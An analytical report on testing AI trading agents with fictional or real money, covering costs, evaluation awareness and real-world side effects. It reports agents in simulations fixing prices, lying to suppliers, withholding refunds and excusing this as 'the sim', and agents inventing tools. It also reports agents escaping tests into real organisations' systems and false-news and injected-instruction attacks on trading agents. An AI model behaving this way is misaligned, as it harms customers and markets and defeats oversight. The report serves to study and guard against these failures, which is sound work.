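With fictional money, the tester risks no capital. Even Alpha Arena's small first season needed $60,000 in real money, and user-funded tests can be far larger. The launch press release for DX Terminal Pro, *DXRG.AI Announces 1,500+ Traders Just Handed $6.1M to AI Agents*, warned users that they could lose everything they deposited. As a group, they got back 92% of their ether. The agents traded about $20 million, so the 2.3% fee alone would have come to about $460,000.

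The other costs differ less between fictional and real money, and more between live tests and the alternatives.

| Cost | Closed simulation | Backtest | Fictional-money test | Real-money test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital at risk | None | None | None | The whole account |
| Data | Little or none | Historical records | Live feed | Live feed |
| Main work for staff | Building the simulator | Cleaning records and checking for leaks | Watching the feed and ledger | Watching the account and protecting the money |
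| Time to cover 50 trading days | Hours or days | Hours or days | Ten weeks | Ten weeks |

An agent's model costs the same to run whether the money is real or not, but models differ enormously in price. For the same 416 situations, DX Research Group paid $8.25 to use Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 to use Claude Fable 5, without finding any measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. That is about 2 cents per decision for one and 49 cents for the other. If other decisions cost the same, the bill for one agent over 50 days would be:

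| Schedule | Decisions | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a day | 50 | $1 | $24 |
| Every hour | 1,200 | $24 | $587 |
| Every 15 minutes | 4,800 | $95 | $2,349 |

On the fastest schedule, Claude Fable 5 would have to earn more than 23% in 50 days to cover its model costs on a $10,000 account, compared with 0.23% on a $1 million account. A tester who doesn't count these costs could therefore recommend an agent that would lose money for a small investor.

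Model use is getting cheaper. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, compared 17 models on coding tasks. A set of 63 runs cost $146 with Claude Fable 5 and $75 with its successor, Fable 5.1, which succeeded in one more run. Trading prompts differ from coding tasks, but a tester could reasonably expect some of the same saving.

Data for a small test can be cheap. LiveTradeBench, for example, took its news articles from Google News. A firm that needs fast quotes or professional news will usually have to buy a licence, and any licence it already has may not allow it to send the data to an outside model. Using fictional money doesn't reduce this cost, because the agent needs the same feed as it would to trade with real money.

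Staff can cost more than the model, because someone has to notice when the feed stops or protective orders fail. At $50 an hour, half an hour of monitoring a day for 50 days costs $1,250, which is 13 times the cheaper model's bill on the fastest schedule. In a real-money test, staff also have to secure accounts and deal with losses.

Calendar time is the hardest requirement of live testing to reduce. None of the 17 models in the Ruby on Rails comparison had been tested in LiveTradeBench, which had ended just over ten months earlier. If an owner waited four years for convincing evidence that a model had a Sharpe ratio of 1, probably nobody would still be using that model.

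### Many copies in one market

Fictional money makes it practical to run many copies of an agent at once. Forty real accounts of $10,000 would tie up $400,000, whereas forty fictional ones require paying only for the model, data and staff. If the agents ran every 15 minutes for 50 days, the model would cost about $3,800 with Qwen3.7-Plus or $94,000 with Claude Fable 5.

The copies reduce only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose luck in the market gives a return a standard deviation of *σ_m*, and differences between copies add *σ_c*. The standard error of the average return of *n* copies is

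$$SE = \sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}}$$

If *σ_m* is 4.7 percentage points and *σ_c* is 2, the standard error is 5.1 points with one copy, 4.8 with five and 4.7 with a hundred. Adding copies barely reduces the error because they all go through the same market rises and falls. If a hundred copies all make money in a rising market, that provides almost no evidence about how they would do in a falling one.

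Copies help much more when comparing two prompts, because most of the luck in the market affects both. With the same numbers, random differences between copies give the comparison a standard error of 2.8 points with one copy of each prompt, but only 0.6 with twenty of each. Twenty of each could show convincingly that one prompt earned two points more than the other in those ten weeks. That prompt might still have earned more because it suited that market, for instance by keeping less money in cash while prices rose.

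Running many copies also gives a tester more chances to pick a lucky one. Xu and colleagues give the example of 12 configurations with five runs each. Picking the best single run, rather than the configuration with the best average, means choosing among 60 candidates instead of 12. If all 60 were equally good and *σ_c* were 2 points, the best would finish about 4.6 points above the average, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst stock traders in LiveTradeBench.

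## Whether agents behave differently when the money is real

Fictional accounts can stand in for real ones only if the agent would trade both the same way. Its trading could depend on whether the gains and losses are real, what the tester tells it about them, and what it believes. These can differ. For example, a tester can describe a fictional balance as real, and the agent can doubt it.

Real stakes can't influence a language model directly. The probability that it takes action *a* depends on its input *x*, which includes the prompt, the results from its tools and any stored memories. If *M* stands for whether the money is real, then

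$$P(a \mid x, M) = P(a \mid x)$$

A person trading their own savings may be nervous even if the screen looks exactly like a practice account, because they know the money is real. A model has only its input, so if real money changes how it trades, the cause must be a cue in the data, an instruction, or a person who acts differently because the money is real.

The equation covers one decision at a time. Different fills lead to different balances, which lead to different later decisions. So Qwen's lower return with real money in the study by Yu, Zhou and colleagues doesn't necessarily show that it recognised the money as real.

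### Cues that give a test away

A live feed removes some of the clearest signs of a test. In a closed simulation, a year can pass in hours, and a backtest may replay news that was in the model's training data. With live data, time passes at its normal rate, the news is new, and web search results match the feed.

An agent could also notice other signs that its money is fictional. Testers often choose round starting balances, such as $10,000 or $100,000. A simple ledger fills every order in full at the quoted price and may never charge funding. Tool descriptions can reveal the simulation directly, as AI-Trader's references to simulated time could.

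How much a cue *c* should change an agent's mind depends on how much more common it is in tests than in real accounts:

$$\frac{P(\text{fictional}\mid c)}{P(\text{real}\mid c)} = \frac{P(c\mid\text{fictional})}{P(c\mid\text{real})}\times\frac{P(\text{fictional})}{P(\text{real})}$$

Suppose every fictional account opens with a round balance, and so do half of real accounts. A round balance then only doubles the odds that the money is fictional. Suppose also that simulated orders always fill at exactly the quoted price, while each real order has a 50% chance of doing so. If the fills are independent, ten in a row at the quoted price multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A tester who wants to hide the test should therefore worry more about the fill rule than the opening balance, although an agent will notice the perfect fills only if it compares them with the quotes.

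Recognising a test is also different from thinking the money is fictional. Alpha Arena was a test with real money, so a model that recognised it as a test would have been wrong to conclude that nothing was at stake.

An agent can also recognise a test from its training data. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had programmed both problems.

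Despite this knowledge, Fable 5.2 came 12th. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have made it timid, but it could also have been a poor negotiator for unrelated reasons. Either way, an owner would need to be careful about using the score to predict how the model would run a real shop.

Realistic surroundings don't reliably prevent suspicion either. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company on Slack, with calendars, private messages and working tools. Agents divided up tasks for four employees, two of whom privately wanted to avoid a colleague, and other agents kept asking for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to protect this preference, 107 gave false or misleading explanations. Some models still showed substantial awareness that they were being evaluated, and Taraz and colleagues found that this didn't suppress deception.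 This partly reassures testers who fear that agents behave well only because they have noticed the test. It doesn't rule out that an agent deceives more freely because it thinks no real colleague will suffer.

A model can also seem to recognise a test when it is only recognising the format of the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models (models anyone can download) to tell test conversations from real use. They scored each model on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect sorting). The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied the prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance. Those models had mostly learned what a benchmark question looks like. A live feed of prices doesn't look like one,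 so they might not recognise a fictional-money test, though newer and larger models might.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena provides the most detailed record of what agents do when they know the money is fictional. In this closed simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and transfer money. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

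Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World. It also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought only from them, although it had ordered from competitors. In a review of its year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and finds no cases of their other deceptive or power-seeking tactics. In one run, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that "the sim" allowed the arrangement, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

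The next model tested, Claude Fable 5, was more aggressive. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

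Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games and broke 11 truces, compared with two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games, or $1.42 per simulated year. It once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

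One broken agreement shows how much the simulation encouraged this. The Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

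Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers share 90 sales equally at $2.15, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every sale earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. Real customers might not walk to another machine to save a cent, so undercutting would gain a seller less in a real market. The management sent a stock reply to every complaint and never intervened. An agent could learn from this that cartels go unpunished, which would encourage collusion whether or not it thought the money was real.

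Some of the models' reasoning referred to the simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thinks such awareness often helped the model excuse its behaviour. But Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", before proposing a price agreement later in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it.

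Andon Labs describes Opus 4.8 as "often aware" of being in a simulation, which is too vague to compare with the model's rate of collusion. Sometimes this awareness seemed to serve as an excuse for misconduct, and sometimes it led the model to consider what punishment the designers had programmed and decline to misbehave.

Not every model exploited the setting. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times without ever taking part, but Andon Labs caught it lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. GPT-6 Astra never lied, whereas GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. These models faced much the same fictional stakes, so the stakes alone can't explain their conduct. To find out how much awareness contributed, a tester would need to compare games where the same model did and didn't think it was in a simulation.

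### Real vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents, which used six models, had served more than 500 people and made more than $14,000 in sales, but none had made a meaningful profit.

These agents were too generous, unlike the arena's, which were too ruthless. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the Happy Hour orders would have cost $493,345 to fulfil and brought in $40. It asked the staff for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

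The agents also invented things to satisfy people. An agent using GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept up the story when an employee challenged it. Another, using the small model gpt-oss-20b, named four imaginary employees in its pricing department. Andon Labs saw no agent seek more power than is normal for a growing business.

The simulated and real settings differ in far more than the money, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that agents exploit simulated people and indulge real ones.

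| | Vending-Bench Arena, 2026 | Real machines, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Mostly released in 2026 | All from 2025 or earlier |
| Customers | Software | People, many of whom tried to trick the agent |
| Competition | Rival agents at the same location | No rival agents described |
| Purchases | The agent places orders | Staff complete the final step |
| Refunds | The agent decides | Staff handle them |

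Staff handled refunds on the real machines, so an agent there had little chance to withhold one, and it had no rivals to fix prices with. Customers tried to fool or manipulate each deployment several times on most days, which exposed a different kind of weakness than the arena's price wars did. The age of the models may matter most, because newer models could be more ruthless in both settings, and their conduct in the arena would look the same.

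Even with real money, the financial consequences were also limited, because staff could reject purchases and the agent could cancel absurd orders, such as one for a Cybertruck, before anyone had to deliver them. Running Opus 5 on a real machine and Sonnet 4 in the arena would control for the difference in models, but separating the effect of real money from that of real customers would require another test.

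### Changing only the words

Framing experiments avoid many of these problems by keeping the model and task the same and changing what the tester tells the model. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests with several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a sentence stating that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%, and adding one stating that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%.

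A belief in real consequences could explain the first fall, but not the second, which was nearly as large. A model may become careful just because both sentences imply that someone will care about the answer. If so, telling a trading agent that its money is real could make it cautious for the same reason that telling it about a test would.

Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed average compliance, although compliance rose in a few mid-sized models, by as much as 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. In a closer study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 2,587 pairs of prompts, the model refused outright in 16.5% of answers with real framing and 10.7% with hypothetical framing. But compliance was almost the same, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because most of the missing refusals had become ambiguous answers.

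Harmful requests are a long way from trades, and most of these models are much smaller than those in live trading tests. A closer match is Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It measured risk-taking through the certainty equivalent (*CE*), the sure amount that a model considers as good as a gamble. The risk premium compares this with the gamble's expected value, *EV*, which is its average payoff:

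$$\text{risk premium} = \frac{CE - EV}{EV}$$

A coin flip that pays $20 or nothing has an expected value of $10. A model that would take a sure $8 over the flip has a risk premium of −20%, so it is risk-averse.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models take different risks when a choice looks like a real decision instead of an abstract bet. They wrote short scenarios about subjects such as pensions, crops and medicine, and others about an AI system's own computing power or autonomy. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the investment scenario. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios the paper charts.

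The investment scenario offered a teachers' pension fund a choice between a projected 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5 turned down the gamble, writing that the fund had obligations to retirees who couldn't easily recover from a shortfall. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it would apply in a textbook exercise too. The realistic version changed the problem itself as well as how real it seemed, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 was more careful because it thought the pensions were real.

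Another part of the study made smaller changes. The models first chose between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers then made the recipient a person instead of the model, and finally added that each token was worth $10 to that person. The table shows how much each change increased the models' caution, measured in tokens, with negative numbers for decreases. The middle column is the total minus the first column.

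| Model | Deciding for a person | Adding money | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 1.82 | −0.40 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.14 | −0.02 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the three models with the largest total increases in caution, nearly all of the increase came from deciding for a person, and mentioning money added little or nothing. If an owner tells an agent "these are my savings", the word "my" may therefore change its behaviour more than the word "savings". Because the two changes were made in sequence, their effects must add up to the total by arithmetic, so this sum does not support Mikaelson and colleagues' conclusion that the changes do not interact. Testing for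 an interaction would also require offering a model money for itself.

Both models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the gamble's expected value increased from $10 to $10 million, Sonnet 5's risk premium went from about −10% to −24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from zero to about −8%. A test with a fictional $10,000 might therefore overstate how boldly an agent would manage $10 million. The tester can avoid this by putting a fictional $10 million in the ledger.

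All of these payoffs were hypothetical, so the experiments only show that models respond to descriptions of stakes, and they don't always respond even to those. When Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on an employee's behalf, 30 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 28 without it.

### What people do with play money

People behave differently when an experimenter actually pays them. In a 2002 study, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered volunteers ten choices between a fairly safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safe lottery pays more on average when that chance is 40% ($1.76 versus $1.60), but the risky one pays more when it is 50% (about $1.98 versus $1.80). Someone who cared only about the average would therefore pick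 the safe lottery four times and then switch, so switching later indicates risk aversion.

Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs in their experiment by 20 or more. People became much more cautious when the larger sums were actually paid, but their choices hardly changed when the sums were hypothetical. Someone trading with fictional money might similarly take risks they would avoid with their savings.

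Four of the language models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested grew more cautious as hypothetical stakes rose, whereas Holt and Laury's volunteers did not. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing descriptions in their training data of how people behave with real money. If so, an agent could act in a fictional-money test much as it would with real money, even without mistaking one for the other.

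Play money doesn't always make people's judgements worse. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that a play-money prediction market on American football games was just as accurate as a real-money one. This is compatible with Holt and Laury's result, because a market price combines many people's bets, so one person's recklessness can offset another's caution. A single agent's decisions aren't averaged in this way. The play-money traders also had reputations to build, an incentive with no obvious equivalent for a model.

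### The missing experiment

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varies both whether the money is real and what the tester tells the agent about it. Such an experiment would need four groups of agents with the same model, scaffold and market. In the table, the first letter shows whether the money is fictional (F) or real (R), and the second shows which of these the tester tells the agent it is.

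| | Tester calls the money fictional | Tester calls the money real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money is fictional | FF: true | FR: false |
| Money is real | RF: false | RR: true |

If *Y* is a group's average for some behaviour, such as the leverage it uses, the effects of the instruction and the money are

$$E_{\text{told}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{FR} - Y_{FF}) + (Y_{RR} - Y_{RF})\right]$$

$$E_{\text{money}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{RF} - Y_{FF}) + (Y_{RR} - Y_{FR})\right]$$

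Suppose agents use sixfold leverage when told the money is fictional and fourfold leverage when told it is real, whether or not that is true. The instruction then has an effect of −2 and the money itself has none. A tester who compared only FF and RR, the two groups told the truth, would see the same drop from six to four and might attribute it to the money.

Any effect of real money should come through fills and other cues in the account, or through people. Staff will probably watch real accounts more closely and step in sooner. The testers should therefore set identical automatic limits for all four groups and record every human intervention.

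Testers need to measure separately whether a trading agent believes its money is real, since it may not accept what they tell it. Asking the agent during the test would give it a new cue, so a tester can instead save its inputs and ask a separate copy. The copy's answer may still be incomplete. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's internal activity could be used to distinguish tests from real use almost perfectly, even when rewording had pushed the accuracy of its answers below chance. With an open-weight model, a tester could examine both the answers and the internal activity.

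The experiment would be affordable if it measured conduct instead of profit. If leverage varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2, detecting a change of 1 with 80% probability takes about 63 accounts with each instruction, so four groups of 32 would be enough. Half of the 128 accounts would hold real money, for a total of $640,000 at $10,000 each or $32,000 at $500 each. A tester with less to spend could start with only FF and FR, which test the instruction without real money. As with any live test, the result would apply only to the market conditions of those weeks.

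### Lying to agents, and agents that think it's a game

Two of the four groups require the tester to lie. Some tests already involve deception. For example, Andon Labs posed as Project Vend's wholesaler. According to the Andon Labs safety report, the company also told the agents on its real vending machines that nobody else could see their private notes, and then monitored the notes.

One objection to telling agents that fictional money is real is that the lie stops working. Testers publish their methods, developers train later models on those publications, and the models learn that claims about real money are often false. Fable 5.2's memory of the Vending-Bench paper shows that knowledge of published tests can reach a model. This would also cause problems outside tests, because an owner who truthfully warns an agent that its mistakes will cost real money needs the agent to believe the warning.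 Some people also object that deceiving agents wrongs them, but the practical argument doesn't depend on that.

A tester can avoid lying to the agents by assigning real money at random. The tester could tell one group that each account has a 10% probability of holding real money and another that the probability is 90%, then draw lots at those rates. Both statements would be true, and comparing the groups would show how the agents respond to a higher probability of real stakes. But mentioning the lottery reveals the experiment. It is simpler to ask the agent to act as if the money were real, which is also honest but gives the agent no reason to believe that it is.

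Mistaking real money for fictional money is more dangerous than the reverse. If an agent withholds a refund because it thinks the customer is software, a real customer loses the money. Fictional accounts are so easy to create that they could outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. An agent that knew this and had no other information would be right to give odds of 1,000 to 1 that it was in a test. If it acted on that guess, it would also be careless with real accounts, where its mistakes can harm people.

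Agents have already made this kind of mistake outside finance. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet. Test environments can also fail to contain agents. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

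An owner who moves an agent to real money can tell it about the change and let it check its balance against an outside record, such as Hyperliquid's public list of trades. But a suspicious enough agent could decide that the record was fake too. Limits outside the agent's control work whether or not it believes the money is real. For example, customers of one of Andon Labs' real machines copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person still had to complete the purchase.

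## How a fictional-money test can affect the real world

Fictional money guarantees only that the tester can't lose money on the agent's trades. If the agent has a brokerage key, an email account or a web browser, it can still affect people outside the test. Anyone who can publish a web page or a social media post can also influence the agent.

### Orders that reach a real account

Brokers design practice accounts to work like real ones, which makes it easy to move an agent from one to the other, even by accident. Suppose the trading software reads a web address and a key from a settings file. If someone pastes in the details of a real account, the next order goes to a real exchange, even though the agent's prompt hasn't changed. This mistake is easier to make in a system like DXAP, which ran a few real accounts alongside its paper ones.

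An accident at the broker Knight Capital is a useful analogy, although it didn't involve a test. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes it in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In July 2012, Knight was installing new order-handling code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the eighth server the flag switched it back on.

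Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore didn't stop sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

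Knight's software had permission to trade with real money, which an agent in a fictional-money test should never have. But forgotten code on a machine with access to the market caused the failure, and a tester could easily forget to remove a real account's key from a machine.

### Messages to real people

If an agent that runs a shop emails a real wholesaler to order 100 cans, the wholesaler may set them aside, turn away another buyer and send an invoice that the agent can't pay with fictional money. Even a price inquiry takes up someone's time, and an agent can send hundreds.

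Project Vend avoided this by having Andon Labs play the wholesaler, although Claudius could still bother Anthropic's employees.

### Trades that people copy

A test can also move real money when people following it copy the agents' trades. Within days of Alpha Arena's start in October 2025, a service called Coinpilot let users automatically copy the six models' trades, according to Blockchain.News' *TryCoinPilot Launches 6 LLM Copy-Trading Strategies* (2025).

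Cryptocurrency exchanges soon offered similar products. BingX (2025) launched a contest between the same six models that November and invited users to "Watch, Copy, and Win". In March 2026, Bitget (2026) began letting users copy the trades of agents from a benchmark that had run for just over three months, too short a time to reliably separate skill from luck.

Followers can lose money even when the agent makes a profit. On 20 October, blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025) listed DeepSeek V3.1 as the leader, with a gain of 38.67%. The model finished the contest with a gain of 4.9%. Before fees, someone who started copying it at the first figure and stayed until the end would have had a return of

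$$\frac{1.049}{1.3867} - 1 \approx -24\%$$

Alpha Arena used real money, but a leaderboard of fictional accounts could also attract followers, whose trades could distort the test. Suppose an agent makes a fictional purchase of an obscure Polymarket contract at 20 cents, and 100 followers each buy $50 worth. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that, for the least prominent contracts, $5,000 of net buying accompanies a price rise of almost 5 cents. If the buying caused the rise, the ledger would show a gain of about 24% that came entirely from the followers' trades. The followers would have paid more than 20 cents, and would push the price down again if they all tried to sell.

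Changpeng Zhao, a co-founder of the exchange Binance, raised a similar concern about Alpha Arena. According to blocmates, he argued that AI strategies could become self-fulfilling if enough people shared them, because their combined trades would move the market.

### Test data that looks real

People can also mistake test data for real data. On 3 July 2017, after US stock markets had closed early for a holiday, trading screens and financial websites showed Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies at exactly $123.47 a share. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) explains that the Nasdaq exchange had sent out its daily test data and several providers, including Google and Bloomberg itself, had displayed it as real. Amazon's shares had opened at about $973, so they appeared to have fallen by 87%. DW reported that bewildered clients called finance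 houses in Asia to ask what had happened.

Nasdaq said nobody had traded at the false prices. But Moneylife's *Price glitch leaves tech giants stocks fixed at USD123.47* cites traders in Hong Kong who reported seeing a handful of such trades, many of which were later cancelled. Nasdaq blamed the data providers for the errors and pointed out that one of them, FactSet, had shown the correct prices. However, PYMNTS cites a person familiar with another provider who said Nasdaq had changed its test procedure without telling anyone.

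A tester who publishes an agent's trades could cause the same confusion on a smaller scale, especially if other software reads them automatically. Exchanges often test with special ticker symbols and historical data, as Corvo notes in *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies’ Stock Prices Crashing* (2017). Using historical data would turn a fictional-money test into a backtest, but the tester can mark every trade as simulated, both in the data and on the web page.

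### Actions nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

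The Hugging Face case did not involve trading, but a trading agent that has a browser and can run code could also leave its test. If its only goal is a high fictional balance, it might look for a way to edit the ledger. An agent that mistakes real systems for part of a simulation has even less reason to be careful with them.

### False reports and hidden instructions

A live feed can include lies. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in market value.

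In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how often false reports change a trading agent's decisions. Their agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, received prices, technical indicators and news about a stock and replied with an order. They recorded its normal decision for each of 15 US stocks, then added one of 25 misleading items to its input. They ran each combination of stock and item ten times, for 3,750 runs in total, and counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. They put the items directly into the agent's input, so no real investor could read them.

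The attacks succeeded in 61.7% of runs. Two short false reports worked every time on all 15 stocks. One claimed that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. The agent repeated its normal decision in all 150 control runs, which contained no false items, so random variation is unlikely to explain the attacks' success.

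Wang and Saxena also tried text that gave the agent instructions, such as to ignore its previous ones. These attacks succeeded in only 13.8% of 3,000 runs. However, this agent had no tools, so an instruction could do little more than change an order. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about an agent with an email account, which might follow a hidden instruction on a web page to write to a customer or reveal a password.

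The paper attributes much of the success of false news to surface signs of credibility. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. But the researchers tested these changes on only one stock, with five runs each, so the drop might be smaller elsewhere.

Larger models resisted more of the attacks. In a smaller test with five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of runs and GPT-5 in 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of runs when the false item came first and looked like an ordinary headline, but never when the researchers added the same item at the end and labeled it as adversarial. Newer models may do better, but an owner shouldn't assume so from a test that labels the false items.

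In a fictional-money test, a false report can make the result unreliable without lowering the agent's returns, so a tester who looks only at returns could prefer a manipulated agent. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks and repeatedly gave the agent false reasons to buy. Accounts that started with $10,000 ended with $1,309 more, on average, than accounts without the false reports, mostly because of one stock, the chipmaker Micron. But their maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 7.9 percentage points larger on average.

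False information can also come through an agent's tools. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an attack that puts a compromised server between the agent and its sources of prices and social media posts. The server returns false prices and false posts that support them, so the agent can't detect the deception by comparing the two. The paper also describes a simpler attack that changes only the news.

To check how easily a false report misleads an agent, a tester can show it the same market with and without the report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses this design with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times, and half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation.

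Fixing the problem is harder, because true breaking news often looks like a convincing lie. Wang and Saxena reduced the success rate of false news to 9% by having several analyst agents report to a central trader. When the agents debated instead, the rate stayed at about 75%. But the test covered only eight stocks, and the central trader would have traded just one of them without any false news, so the result doesn't show whether this arrangement would also ignore true reports.

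False news does more harm when the agent can affect people outside the test. If an agent reads a false report that a supplier has gone bankrupt, it may email customers to cancel their orders. If people copy its trades, a single false post that leads the agent to sell could lead them to sell too.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Testers can block most of these effects, but each safeguard takes something away from the test.

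| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the test loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only credentials | Real orders and withdrawals | Experience with the real order system |
| One-way feed | Actions on websites and other systems | The agent's own research |
| Separate ledger | Mix-ups between practice and real accounts | The exchange's own simulated fills |
| Blocked outgoing messages | Contact with suppliers and customers | Their real replies |
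| Delayed publication | Copying of current trades | Immediate public scrutiny |
| A human who can stop the run | Harm that would otherwise continue | Evidence of what the agent would have done next |

The simplest protection against accidental orders is to keep the keys to real accounts off the machine. If the test needs data from a real account, a read-only key lets the software see the account without trading or withdrawing money. Before the test begins, the tester can try to place a tiny order with the key and check that the exchange rejects it.

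With a one-way feed, separate software collects prices and news and passes copies to the agent, which has no internet access. This prevents the agent from filling in an order form or entering another system, but it also stops it from checking a suspicious story elsewhere. A careful agent may then look gullible in the test. One compromise is to let the agent request pages from approved websites. This isn't perfectly one-way, since even a search query sends information out.

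A ledger with no connection to a broker removes the risk of pasting in the wrong account details. But the tester then has to simulate fills without a practice environment like the one OKX provides. The agent should also be unable to write to the ledger, or it could raise its balance without trading.

If the tester blocks the agent's outgoing messages, someone, such as a staff member, has to play the suppliers and invent their replies. Alternatively, staff can approve each message before it goes to a real supplier. The agent then gets real replies, but waiting for approval slows it down, and the messages take up the supplier's time. Telling the supplier about the test would be fair, but a supplier who knows that no order will follow may not bother to offer a good price.

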